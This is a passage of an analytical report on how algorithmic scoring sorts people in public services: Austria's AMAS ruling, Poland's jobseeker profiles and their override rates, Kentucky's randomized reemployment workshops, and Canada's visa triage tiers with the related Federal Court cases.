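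The court therefore concluded that the advisers' involvement was substantive and "not merely formal". It distinguished the SCHUFA case on the ground that AMS advisers had real authority to decide. Authority alone can't be the difference, though, because the bank's staff in the SCHUFA case could presumably have approved the loan too. If the distinction holds, it is because the AMS also had the interview, the duty to depart from the score and the monitoring.

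The interview is the strongest evidence among these measures, because it gives an adviser a reason to disagree with the software. Protecting corrections from being overwritten is sensible, but it helps only jobseekers whose advisers make corrections. The duty to depart from the score applies only when an adviser already disagrees with it, and automation bias makes her less likely to disagree.

PPC Land does not report how the court responded to the authority's earlier point about shorter appointments. Meaningful human involvement requires time. An adviser with ten minutes might hold the interview and read the explanation but have no time left to check whether it is right.

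### Instructions and behaviour

The authority had submitted expert reports suggesting that people tend to adopt a system's recommendations without exercising their own discretion, but the court found "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the clear guidelines and the controls.

The authority had evidence about people in general, while the AMS had evidence about its own rules. PPC Land's account gives no figure for how often advisers in the pilot changed a jobseeker's group. In the reasoning it reports, the court inferred how advisers would act from what they had to do, could do and had learned to do.

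There is a good case for that decision. The ban was meant to stop a national rollout that had not begun, so nobody could yet observe how staff would behave in it. If courts required such observations, no public body could ever introduce a tool of this kind, however carefully it designed the human role. A regulator that bans something should also have to explain why it thinks a breach is likely, and pointing to a general human tendency may not be enough when the organisation has taken specific steps to counter it.

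But AMAS had been in a pilot since the end of 2018, so advisers had been using it for more than a year and a half when the authority banned it. The 2025 ruling describes monitoring designed to record their changes. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had sent back the question of the *extent* to which other factors counted, and a list of things advisers may consider doesn't answer it. Under the same guidelines, advisers might have changed one group assignment in three because of motivation, or one in three hundred.

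It is also debatable who should have had to supply the evidence. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU repeated that an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, including lawfulness. On that basis, the AMS should have had to show that its advisers were really deciding, and a lack of evidence either way would have counted against it. Like the stricter German courts in the credit cases, the Federal Administrative Court in effect left the proof to the side that alleged the profiling was decisive. Here, however, that side was a regulator with powers to investigate, not a customer who could see only her own refusal.

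A low override rate would have been consistent with careful work, because good advisers would often have agreed with a good model. A rate close to zero would have been harder to reconcile with careful work, given how much information AMAS left out, and a rate of 20 or 30 per cent would have been strong evidence for the AMS's position. It would also have helped to know whether advisers moved people up or down, because moving someone up from the low group could give them access to an expensive course.

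The AMS could also have asked some of its pilot advisers to record a group after the interview but before seeing the software's result. Comparing these with the groups they chose afterwards would have shown how much the score influenced them. If advisers had put 30 of 100 people in the low group without the score and 45 with it, guidelines about independent judgement would have been a weak defence. If the groups had been nearly the same, the AMS would have had a far better defence than any training plan.

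By 2025 it was probably too late for any of this. Kopf said that the authority's order also covered data storage, and that in the autumn of 2020 the AMS had to delete everything it had done and developed in connection with AMAS. That presumably included any record of the pilot advisers' changes. His account is hard to reconcile with PPC Land's, which says the AMS kept a voluntary pilot going until the courts had clarified the law, but it is more likely to be correct because he ran the organisation. If he is right, the court was judging a system that had been gone for five years, and little may have been left of it except written rules.

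This makes the ruling a weak precedent for systems already in use. PPC Land presents it as a framework for other organisations, consisting of human oversight, training, protection against automatic overwriting and a way to appeal. Any organisation can copy that list in a few weeks. But one that has run its system for two years can also count what its staff have done, as happened in Poland's job centres, so a court would have much less reason to rely on the manual alone.

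### Nobody decided whether the groups mattered

Under the test the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set in 2023, AMAS fell under Article 22 only if the score was decisive in assigning a jobseeker to a group and the jobseeker was affected legally or in a similarly significant way. According to accounts of the 2025 ruling, the court found that the first condition was not met, so it did not need to decide the second.

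The summary in Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in a database kept by the EU's agency for living and working conditions, likewise attributes the result to the advisers' authority to override the system with additional information, and does not discuss how much a placement mattered. It also states that the court found AMAS was not prohibited "profiling". This is misleading, because AMAS was profiling, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had said, and the GDPR does not prohibit profiling as such.

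One reason the Verwaltungsgerichtshof gave for hearing the appeal was that no high court had ruled on what a similarly significant effect is. It then sent the case back without ruling on this itself. Because the authority had acted on its own initiative and not on a jobseeker's complaint, no court had to examine what a particular person in the low group had lost.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether the effect was significant. The AMS could argue that the low group kept nearly all the support, that nobody was entitled to an expensive course, and that every employment service has to ration such courses. On the other side, the Working Party lists decisions that affect access to education as examples of significant effects, and retraining is at least close to education. For a 52-year-old who can no longer do her old job, retraining may be the only realistic way back into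 skilled work. The effect could also last if a longer case lowers the score further.

The argument about rationing seems the weakest of these. Article 22 applies to who, or what, does the choosing, and does not stop an employment service from giving its most expensive courses to the people it expects to benefit. On balance, losing access to specialised training looks significant for jobseekers who wanted it and could have used it, but not for many others in the same group. A court would then have to choose between judging the group as a whole and judging each person in it, the difficulty Binns and Veale predicted.

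### A victory for a deleted system

The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal against its 2025 ruling, but according to Eurofound, the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) could still try an extraordinary one. The authority's report on 2025 mentions neither the AMAS ruling nor an appeal in its selection of court decisions. This is only weak evidence that the authority did not appeal, since the selection is not meant to be complete and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof might not have decided an appeal by then. *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a report from the regional news site VOL.AT, treats the annulment as final.

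In its December 2025 decision limiting the right to an explanation, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled another judgment of the same lower court, which had again failed to make the necessary findings, including on whether an automated result had played a decisive role. By then there were findings in the AMAS case, but they were largely about rules and safeguards. An appeal could have tested whether such findings are enough, a question the Verwaltungsgerichtshof has not decided.

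The question has no practical effect on the AMS, which has no system left to use, although Eurofound's summary refers to the "continued use" of AMAS. Kopf welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the service had acted legally, and put the value of the destroyed work at about 2.5 million euros. He said that the AMS would not revive AMAS because too much time had passed, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. A more complex model may predict better, but it would probably make the adviser's job harder by giving her less to check. With a regression on ten inputs, she can see that a back problem and a long case lowered the score, and decide whether they should have.

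## Jobseekers in Poland and Kentucky: how often staff changed the group, and what the group did

From May 2014 until 2019, job centres across Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. As with AMAS, Austria's job-chances algorithm, the software proposed a group and staff could change it. But the Polish system ran nationwide for years, so there are figures for how often staff changed the group. It is harder to find out how such sorting affects people, and the best evidence comes from an experiment with benefit claimants in Kentucky in the 1990s.

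### Twenty-four questions

Polish job centres had little to offer when profiling began. In 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people got a place on any employment programme, such as training or a subsidised job, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). About 90 per cent of the unemployed counted as a priority under the old rules, so local staff had to choose among them. The labour ministry wanted more control over that choice.

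Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) later described the procedure in *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018). The questionnaire had 24 questions. The computer filled in the first eight from the person's registration, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work. A counsellor asked the other 16 and matched the person's replies to a fixed list of answers. The ministry advised counsellors not to show the list to jobseekers, in case jobseekers picked whichever answers would get them the most help.

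The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning worse prospects. Little schooling, long unemployment, not looking for work independently and registering to claim social assistance all scored highly. Twelve questions measured a person's "distance from the labour market", eleven measured their readiness to work, and one counted towards both. The software added up the points, applied a weighting and compared the result with fixed cutoffs.

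The result put the person in one of three triage groups, which the law called profiles of assistance. Profile I, for people with the best prospects, offered job placement and, where staff thought it justified, extras such as training or a grant to start a business. People in profile II could get almost everything the job centre offered. People in profile III lost access to the ordinary programmes. Under the law they could get group counselling, workshops and supported work instead, but job centres hardly ever ran these. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, conclude that most people in profile III were offered no support. In one office they studied, counsellors saw some of these people only twice a year, but met people in profile II as often as once a week.

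### Groups sized in advance

The IC value in Austria estimated a person's chance of finding work, but the Polish score did not. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal ministry documents showing that officials had tried out versions of the formula on pilot data until it split people into the three profiles in a ratio of roughly 20 to 60 to 20. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) had already found that the ministry fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of its analyses.

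The ministry later changed the target to 15–70–15 without announcing it. It estimated that the change affected the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Someone could therefore be moved to a different profile even if their circumstances had stayed the same.

In practice the groups matched neither target. Over the first two years about 70 per cent of people went into profile II and about 30 per cent into profile III, with hardly anyone in profile I. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, has published similar shares of 2 per cent for profile I, 65 for profile II and 33 for profile III. Profile III was about twice as large as the ministry's second target allowed. Perhaps the pilot had included a different mix of people, or counsellors recorded answers differently once the results had consequences.

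### Fewer than one change in a hundred

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors changed the computed profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, citing a letter that the labour ministry sent to the heads of job centres in 2015. They do not give the exact period, but it must fall within roughly the system's first year and a half. They also report that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and profiling each of them once would produce one or two changes at a rate of 0.58 per cent.

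Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a later figure that is higher but still low. Citing Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), they report that staff corrected the software's answer in “below 4 per cent” of cases.

National averages also hide big differences between offices. The Trybunał Konstytucyjny cited an early survey of 35 job centres. Staff at some centres changed profiles fairly often on their own initiative, while staff at others almost never changed them, or did so only when the jobseeker asked in writing. Offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed a lot, so local habits probably mattered as well as the quality of the scores.

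The rate was low partly because changing a profile took more work than accepting it. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed the profile. An on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could check these records.

The interviews were also short. They averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 more than two thirds took four minutes or less. That left about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor was supposed to ask, so she might well know little about the person beyond what she had just typed in.

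The ministry's manual also defined the purpose of changes narrowly. Staff could depart from the result when a jobseeker's attitude did not seem to match their answers, so the override was meant for catching dishonesty. The manual gave no guidance to counsellors who thought the jobseeker was honest and the formula was wrong.

### Deciding through the answers

The override rate is still a poor measure of how much influence staff had, because counsellors chose 16 of the answers that went into the score. One question, about what made it hard for the person to take a job, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. Some counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for homeless people they ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Another approach was to make sure they ended up in profile III whatever their automatic score.

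A counsellor who picks answers with a particular profile in mind does not need to override the result, and the system records her as agreeing with it. An override rate close to zero in Poland might therefore partly mean that counsellors had already decided when they chose the answers, whereas for AMAS it would have suggested that advisers were not really deciding.

This hardly counts as meaningful human involvement. The jobseeker couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked. The counsellor didn't have to justify those answers, even when they put someone in the wrong profile, but did have to justify a change of profile that might have helped. One man in Poznań told his job centre that the profile was not his because the answers were the official's. He refused to cooperate further and lost his registration as unemployed. In 2015 an administrative court upheld that decision, finding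 that he had persistently refused to answer questions.

### What the constitutional court decided

The Polish ombudsman challenged the profiling rules in December 2016 on two main grounds, and the constitutional court accepted one of them in June 2018.

The ombudsman's first complaint was that jobseekers had no separate right of appeal against a profile. Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital-rights group that had studied the system using statistics from 100 job centres, also wanted such a right. The court held that the constitution did not require one. A profile ruled out some kinds of help but did not entitle anyone to the rest, so it was only a preliminary step towards later decisions. Jobseekers could dispute their profile when they challenged those decisions.

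This is close to the single-decision reading of Article 22, although the court was interpreting the Polish constitution, not the GDPR. It rejected the government's view that profiling was a purely technical step. Turning someone's circumstances into points and then into a profile involved assessing that person, and the court recognised that this was very important to the unemployed.

A second case from Poznań shows how the delayed challenge could work. The authorities refused a woman a grant to continue her education because the job centre had put her in profile III four months earlier, and that profile did not include such grants. In September 2016 the administrative court annulled the refusal. It said that profiling must not be automated or rest only on a one-off questionnaire, and told the authorities to assess her again.

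She won, but only because she had applied and had a refusal to challenge. Someone who learns that profile III excludes grants may reasonably decide not to apply. That person never receives a decision, and under the constitutional court's approach has no obvious way to dispute the profile in court. The ministry said they could ask the job centre for a new profile, but no law clearly gave them a right to one.

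The ombudsman's second complaint succeeded. The Polish constitution requires a statute to specify what information public bodies collect about people and how. The employment statute specified almost none of this. A ministerial regulation listed the factors in general terms, while the scoring rules and the counsellor's power to change a profile appeared only in the questionnaire and manual, which the ministry did not publish. The court ruled unanimously that the provision delegating these matters to the minister was unconstitutional.

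Poland's data protection authority had told the court that the law did not rule out profiles produced solely by automated processing, and that it lacked the safeguards this would require. The authority mentioned Article 22 of the GDPR, which had applied for less than two weeks when the court gave judgment. The court recorded the objection but made no ruling on automation, so the judgment cannot be cited to show that Polish profiling was a solely automated decision or that the counsellors' role was too weak.

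The judgment also allowed Poland to keep profiling. The court left the provision in force for 12 months so that parliament could write proper rules into the statute, but the government chose to scrap the system, which ended in 2019. The system's unpopularity was probably a major reason. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

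### Why a gap between groups proves little

An agency that sorts people by their prospects should expect employment to differ between the profiles even if the sorting has no effect on anyone. So, as with the refusal rates in the invented visa office, a gap in employment would not show what effect the sorting had.

In an invented example, 1,000 people in profile II all get help and 1,000 people in profile III get none. After a year, 500 people in profile II have jobs, compared with 200 in profile III. A critic might blame the sorting for the whole gap of 300 jobs.

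Suppose 280 of the people in profile III would have found work with the same help as the others. Then 80 fewer of them found work because they were placed there, and the other 220 of the 300-person gap would have existed anyway. If only 200 would have found work even with that help, the placement made no difference to how many did. The job centre's records would be the same in both cases, because they show only the 500 and the 200.

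Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, draw this distinction with two diagrams. In the first, an agency has calculated risk scores but does not use them. The scores can still predict who will stay unemployed, because things like education affect both the score and the person's chance of a job, but changing someone's score would not affect them. In the second, staff use the score to decide who gets which programme, and that decision can affect the outcome, so the score can help to cause what it predicts.

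Once a system is running, its data mix how hard people were to place with the effects of the group they were put in. If a job centre stops helping people in the low group and fewer of them find work, the records will make it look as if they were hard to place all along. The next model, if built from those records, will include the effects of the first one.

Being put in profile III probably reduced people's chances of a job by less, on average, than in the example. In evaluations from richer countries, employment programmes have small positive effects, according to Zezulka and Genin, with large differences between programmes and between people. Polish job centres also had so few places that most people in profile II would not have got one. If a programme raises someone's chance of a job by 8 percentage points, and 13 people in 100 get a place, then losing access lowers the average person's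 chance by about 1 point. The woman in Poznań, though, was refused because of her profile.

### Kentucky's lottery

Since the 1990s, the United States has required its states to profile people who claim unemployment benefit. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that a statistical model predicts which claimants will use up their entitlement, and those at high risk have to attend reemployment workshops. The American system therefore gives more help to people with poor prospects, whereas the Polish one gave them less.

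Comparing the groups directly would be misleading here too, but in the opposite direction, because the claimants who had to attend were those likely to stay on benefit longest. Even if the workshops helped, participants might still have drawn more weeks of benefit than other claimants, and the programme would have looked harmful.

Black, Smith, Berger and Noel (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?*, avoided this problem by using the way Kentucky broke ties between claimants. The state gave each claimant a score from 1 to 20 based on how long the model predicted they would draw benefit. Local offices had a limited number of places and filled them from the highest score down. When there were too few places left for all the claimants with the same score, the state chose among them at random.

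For instance, suppose an office has ten places and eight claimants who score 17 or more. Those eight have to attend. Five more claimants score 16, and a random draw gives two of them the remaining places, while the other three do not have to attend. All five are in the same office at the same time with the same score, so they differ only by chance. One draw is too small to show the effect of attending, since the two chosen might happen to be better at finding jobs. Over hundreds of draws, such differences should roughly even out, leaving the effect of being placed in the compulsory group.

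Claimants placed in that group drew benefit for about 2.2 fewer weeks on average than those who were not. They received about $143 less in benefit and later earned over $1,000 more. The $143 figure is probably the least reliable of the three, because it implies a saving of only about $65 for each week less on benefit, which is oddly low.

Most of the reduction in time on benefit came from people who left early, after learning that they would have to attend but generally before they had received any services, so the workshops themselves can't have caused those exits. Some claimants may have had a job lined up and decided a few more weeks of benefit were not worth the trouble, while others may have started looking harder. The rise in earnings suggests that many of them went into work, although average earnings can rise even if some people gave up their benefit with no job to go to.

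So a group can change what happens to someone before any official has looked at their case or given them any help. In Kentucky, the obligation attached to the group caused this effect. A score of 16 had no such effect on claimants who lost the draw, because it had no consequences for them.

The experiment measures the effect of being placed in the compulsory group. It doesn't measure the effect of human review, because claimants were placed at random and nobody compared placements that staff had checked with placements they had not. The results also cover only claimants whose scores were at the point where places ran out. People with much higher or lower scores might have reacted differently.

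A later federal programme, now called Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessments, combines job-search help with a check that the claimant still qualifies for benefit. Manoli, Michaelides and Patel (2018), in *Long-Term Effects of Job-Search Assistance*, studied an earlier version that Nevada ran in 2009. Nevada selected claimants at random for an eligibility review, and those who qualified then received personal job counselling. The selected claimants spent less time on benefit in the short term, and their employment and earnings stayed higher afterwards. A warning letter alone seems unlikely to produce lasting gains, so the counselling probably helped, although the study's design does not separate its effect from that of the review.

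Poland could have run a similar test. Its job centres already had to turn people away, so they could have drawn lots among jobseekers who scored close to the cutoff between profiles II and III, and opened the ordinary programmes to the winners. The draw would have had to take place after counsellors could no longer change the answers they had entered. Otherwise a counsellor who wanted to help someone could have moved them safely into profile II before the draw.

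## Canada's visa triage: officers decide every refusal

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), sorts visitor-visa applications to find the ones it can approve with the least work, whereas Poland and Kentucky sorted jobseekers to decide who would get help or have to attend a workshop. IRCC's software can approve part of an application, but only an officer can refuse one. The dispute is about what happens to the applications that the software leaves for officers.

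### From rules to tiers

A visitor-visa applicant has to pass two tests, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility covers whether they meet the requirements for a visit, including whether they are likely to leave Canada on time. Admissibility covers matters such as security, criminal records and health. The software deals only with eligibility.

IRCC began using the software in 2018 on online applications from China and India. In January 2022, it announced that it was extending the software to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). Nalbandian (2021) interviewed immigration staff for *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, the fullest account of the early version.

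The software first applies rules that experienced officers wrote. An application goes to an officer for a full review if it shows signs of a problem, such as a possible criminal record, or needs an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone.

The rest go through a second set of rules, which a machine-learning program derived from past applications. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary by the law firm Meurrens Law of records that IRCC released, explains that the program builds a decision tree. It uses either-or questions to split past applications into smaller and smaller groups, in order to find groups that officers almost always treated the same way.

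In an invented example, the tree sorts applicants first by whether they have held a Canadian visa in the past ten years, and then by whether they have a steady job. IRCC might use having both as a rule for approving eligibility if officers had approved 995 of the last 1,000 such applicants, but probably not if they had approved only 900.

The software sorts applications into three tiers, which are the triage groups here. Officers assess everything in Tier 2 and Tier 3 applications, which are of medium and high complexity. For Tier 1, the simplest applications, the software approves eligibility without an officer looking at it. An officer still checks each Tier 1 applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision, but Nalbandian found that officers in the pilot had instructions not to reopen eligibility unless they came across something relevant during the other checks.

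IRCC still wanted a human to be responsible for these approvals, so it made a director general, a senior official, the decision-maker of record for all of them. That official had approved the officers' rules in advance and did not have to see any of the applications.

The machine-learned rules predict what an officer would decide, not whether a visitor will go home. If officers used to doubt a certain kind of applicant without good reason, the training data will contain few approvals of such applicants, and fewer of them will reach Tier 1. The software can't refuse them, but they will get a full review more often than other applicants.

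### Bins, Chinook and risk indicators

Some of IRCC's other tools, which are easy to confuse with the tiers, only assign work. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes one that sorts study-permit applications into bins by their complexity and the expertise they need. Officers with the right experience then take applications from each bin. The tool doesn't approve any applications, but a bin is still a triage group because it affects which officer reads the application.

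Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that IRCC introduced in 2018, copies information from the department's case system into columns so that an officer can see many applications on one screen. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) states that the tool does not use artificial intelligence. An applicant may be subject to both Chinook, which affects how an officer reads an application, and the tiers, which determine whether an officer has to assess eligibility.

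Another tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, scans incoming applications for signs of fraud and other risks. It looks for patterns that resemble earlier cases with bad outcomes, such as those in which the applicant had lied. An officer in a risk assessment unit decides whether to investigate, and passes the results to the officer handling the application. Chinook can also display "risk indicators" from this work. These indicators suggest a problem with an application, whereas a high tier may mean only that it is complicated.

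### The department's case

IRCC mainly argues that the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal, so an officer can still approve a simple application that it wrongly treats as complex. The department also points to the time saved. Its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reported that the system had made assessing the eligibility of simple applications 87 per cent faster, which leaves officers more time for the others.

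Lawyers, policy specialists, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before IRCC uses them. The department keeps the rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their forms to fit, but its own reviewers can understand them. In 2018 the National Research Council reviewed the method, praised it and suggested also trying more complex models. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. Nalbandian recommends an outside review, noting that the council is itself a government body.

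The department says that its assignment tools send applications to suitable officers "without influencing their decisions". According to its published impact assessment for visitor visas, officers do not know the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. An officer who never sees a score can't defer to it, whereas advisers using AMAS in Austria saw both the score and an explanation of it.

Officers can probably work out part of the result, though. An application that arrives with its eligibility already approved must be in Tier 1. One that arrives without an approval is probably in another tier, and an officer who knows how the system works may read it with more suspicion. It isn't possible to tell from the design alone whether officers do this.

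### What approval rates can show

Meurrens Law describes records that include the approval rate for each tier from the system's launch to 28 January 2020. As in Poland, a difference in approval rates between tiers would prove little, because the software puts an application in Tier 1 when officers have nearly always approved similar ones.

IRCC's own quality check is more informative. Each day during the pilot, officers fully reviewed a random tenth of Tier 1 applications without knowing that the software had already found the applicants eligible. Up to February 2020, they agreed with the software 99 per cent of the time.

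In Canada, a full review of Tier 1 applications led to a different answer in about one case in 100. Of 1,000 Tier 1 applications, 100 would get this review, and officers would disagree with the software about one of them. Among the other 900, the software would approve the eligibility of about nine applicants whom an officer would have found ineligible. An officer would therefore have found most Tier 1 applicants eligible too. The problem was much worse in the invented visa office at the start of this report, where the clerk missed most of the discrepancies in routine applications.

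However, the check is less reliable if officers read applications quickly, because they will then miss some of the same problems as the software. A high rate of agreement also shows only that the software matches the officers, who may be wrong. Nalbandian reports that IRCC separately tracks whether admitted visitors cause problems later, which is closer to a test of whether the approvals were right.

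The check provides no evidence about Tiers 2 and 3. An applicant whom an officer found ineligible in those tiers would almost certainly have been found eligible in Tier 1, where the software approves eligibility automatically. But the officer may have had a good reason to refuse, in which case the mistake would be treating Tier 1 too leniently. To find out whether knowing the tier makes officers stricter, IRCC could give the same Tier 3 application to two officers and tell only one of them its tier. Over many applications, a difference in refusal rates between officers who knew the tier and those who didn't would show the effect of knowing it.

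IRCC also says that officers approve most of the visitor record applications that its software does not. Visitor records let people already in Canada extend their stay. For overseas visitor visas, the same was probably not true in 2025. Moving2Canada's *Canadian immigration approval rates January July 2025* (2025) puts the overall approval rate for visitor visas from January to July at 50 per cent. If a fifth of applications were in Tier 1 and 99 per cent of those succeeded, officers would have approved only about 38 per cent of the rest. The real share may differ, but if Tier 1's approval rate was above average, the combined rate for the other tiers was below 50 per cent.

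That gives someone whose application goes to full review little reason to be reassured by a statement about visitor records, though it doesn't mean the sorting causes the refusals.

### What critics say about the other tiers

The critics' main complaint is that a system that only approves people can still treat the others unfairly. Suppose two applicants submit the same weak bank statement. One visited Canada eight years ago, so the software puts her in Tier 1 and approves her eligibility. The other has never been, so an officer reads his statement, doubts that he can pay for the trip and refuses him. The software did not refuse him, but he faced a check that she did not. IRCC can reasonably reply that a person who has already visited and gone home poses less risk. The difference in treatment is harder to defend if he has never visited because officers wrongly refused him before.

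This could matter a great deal for applicants from some countries. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a 2026 news report, notes that no independent review has examined whether the triage produces uneven outcomes. It also reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated study permits after approval rates for French-speaking Africans had fallen as low as 27 per cent, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. That finding was about study permits, but if similar bias affected past decisions on visitor visas, software that learned from those decisions would reproduce some of it by leaving more of these applicants out of Tier 1.

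Another complaint is delay, which is difficult to assess. If everyone waited 100 days without triage, Tier 1 applicants might wait 20 days with it. The others might wait 80, because officers have more time for them, or 120, because the department has moved staff elsewhere. Triage creates a gap between the groups in both cases, but it makes people wait longer only in the second. Assessing the complaint would require comparing waiting times for similar applications before and after the department introduced the software.

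Critics also doubt that the full review is thorough. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that, based on internal IRCC figures, officers appear to spend less than two minutes on each temporary-resident application. If so, that is a serious problem for a department that relies on its officers' judgement. An average can hide big differences, though. If half the applications took 30 seconds and the other half took three minutes, the average would be one minute and 45 seconds. But even three minutes is a short time to read someone's bank statements, employment letters and travel plans.

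Ziaie Moayyed also argues that officers may look for reasons to refuse an application once the department has flagged it as high-risk, which would be a form of automation bias. She says she has seen risk-indicator language only a handful of times in thousands of refusal files, so any influence the flags have on officers rarely shows in those files.

Applicants have no formal way to challenge their tier, according to Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer. The records they can obtain contain no simple note showing whether automated triage played a part. IRCC replies that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider. That helps applicants who think the officer misread a document, but it doesn't explain why an officer had to review their application when others went through automatically.

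### What applicants wrote on Reddit

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the official account of the triage with what applicants wrote about Canadian visas on Reddit. Their official sources were IRCC's impact assessment and the National Research Council's review. In September 2025, they collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five immigration forums.

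A computer program sorted the posts by topic into 42 clusters. Only three were specifically about visitor visas, and they contained roughly 160 posts, about 5 per cent of the total. One dealt with refusals, another with waiting times, and the third with when and how to apply. The researchers read these posts closely and described three asymmetries between the official account and applicants' experience.

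The first, which they call epistemic, is about knowledge. Officials can inspect the decision tree, while applicants have to guess what counted. One user described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a four-hour stop in Canada for insufficient finances. The friend had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, and the user asked if that was too little. Others answered such questions with advice from their own applications, such as showing proof of property or a letter from an employer.

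The jurisdictional asymmetry concerns where people apply from. IRCC describes a uniform procedure, but users asked whether their nationality or a US visa would change how they were treated. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply with his family or alone, and how much money to show. The researchers found that the impact assessment covers testing for gender bias but includes little about nationality or wealth.

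The asymmetry they call temporal-relational concerns how waiting affects people's lives. A user whose parents had been refused visitor visas later became pregnant and wanted them with her for the birth in November. She worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances. The impact assessment, meanwhile, describes the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

These posts are good evidence of how little applicants know and why delay matters to them, but much weaker evidence about the triage. Nobody posting could tell which tier they were in, and the users rarely mentioned the software. An officer in an office without triage could have refused the transit passenger in the same words.

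The sample is also missing deleted posts, and Das and colleagues do not treat it as representative of public opinion. People who got a visa quickly have little reason to ask strangers for help, so the posts probably come disproportionately from applicants who had trouble. The researchers' conclusion that triage mostly speeds up applications that were already easy is plausible, but it is supported more by how the system works than by the Reddit posts.

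### Three refusals in the Federal Court

A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court for judicial review. The court decides whether the officer's decision was reasonable given the evidence and the law, and whether the procedure was fair, but not whether the person should get a visa. Applicants have used this route to challenge IRCC's technology, but the best-known cases are about Chinook or a suspected algorithm, not the visitor-visa tiers.

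Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a lift and escalator business in Canada. An officer refused the application after five months, partly because the business plan's revenue forecasts were speculative. Haghshenas argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence, namely Chinook. The Federal Court (2023) accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but dismissed his case because an officer had made the decision. Justice Henry Brown called the use of artificial intelligence "irrelevant" and said that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance". He also held that the delay did not entitle Haghshenas to a fairer procedure.

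The ruling's factual basis is odd, because IRCC says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, writes that nobody had explained to the court how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's description. But the judge's reasoning would apply equally to a tool that did use artificial intelligence, because it depends on who made the final decision.

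In *Luk* (2024), a self-represented applicant from Hong Kong wanted to study baking and pastry arts management. He argued that an algorithm had refused him and that the officer might be only an assistant "filling in for the computer". The Federal Court found no evidence of this. It added that help from an algorithm would not by itself make a procedure unfair, and that fairness would depend on the facts, including the procedure and the officer's reasons. The decision leaves slightly more room than *Haghshenas* to challenge the technology, if the applicant has evidence.

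Fatemah Mehrara had better evidence, but she won on other grounds. She was an Iranian chemical engineer who had run a production business until the pandemic and wanted to take a management degree in Canada. An officer doubted that her studies made sense and refused both her study permit and her son's visa. The Federal Court (2024) set the refusals aside in October because the officer had not addressed her detailed explanation of why she needed the degree.

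Her lawyers, including Ziaie Moayyed, also argued that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgement and that the court should see what it had displayed. They filed an affidavit of more than 1,100 pages by William Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies these systems. The judge, Michael Battista, called the concern about the officer's judgement speculative. The government disputed the lawyers' estimate of how long the officer had spent on the applications, and Battista said it rested on untested assumptions. He also refused to drop the legal presumption that officers have considered all the evidence.

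The government also did not have to produce the Chinook records, because the officer's temporary notes were not her reasons and the case system showed that the application had no risk indicators. Battista left open what would happen if an application did have them. He warned that IRCC's practice of deleting all Chinook material every day "may not reflect best practice", because a duty to justify decisions means little if nobody can find out how officials made them.

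### Why the triage stays out of court

These judgments do not show that the triage is fair, because the court examined whether the officer drew a reasonable conclusion from the check. If the woman with the mismatched employment dates had applied to Canada, a court would probably have upheld her refusal, even if the software had approved other applicants with the same mismatch. Her complaint is about who had to undergo the check, which the court did not examine.

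Mehrara's success has the same limitation. The court sent her application and her son's to a different officer, which was an appropriate remedy for poor reasoning. Her son had applied for a temporary resident visa, which the tiers cover, but the judgment does not discuss the tiers. An applicant can therefore get a refusal overturned without learning how the department sorted the application.

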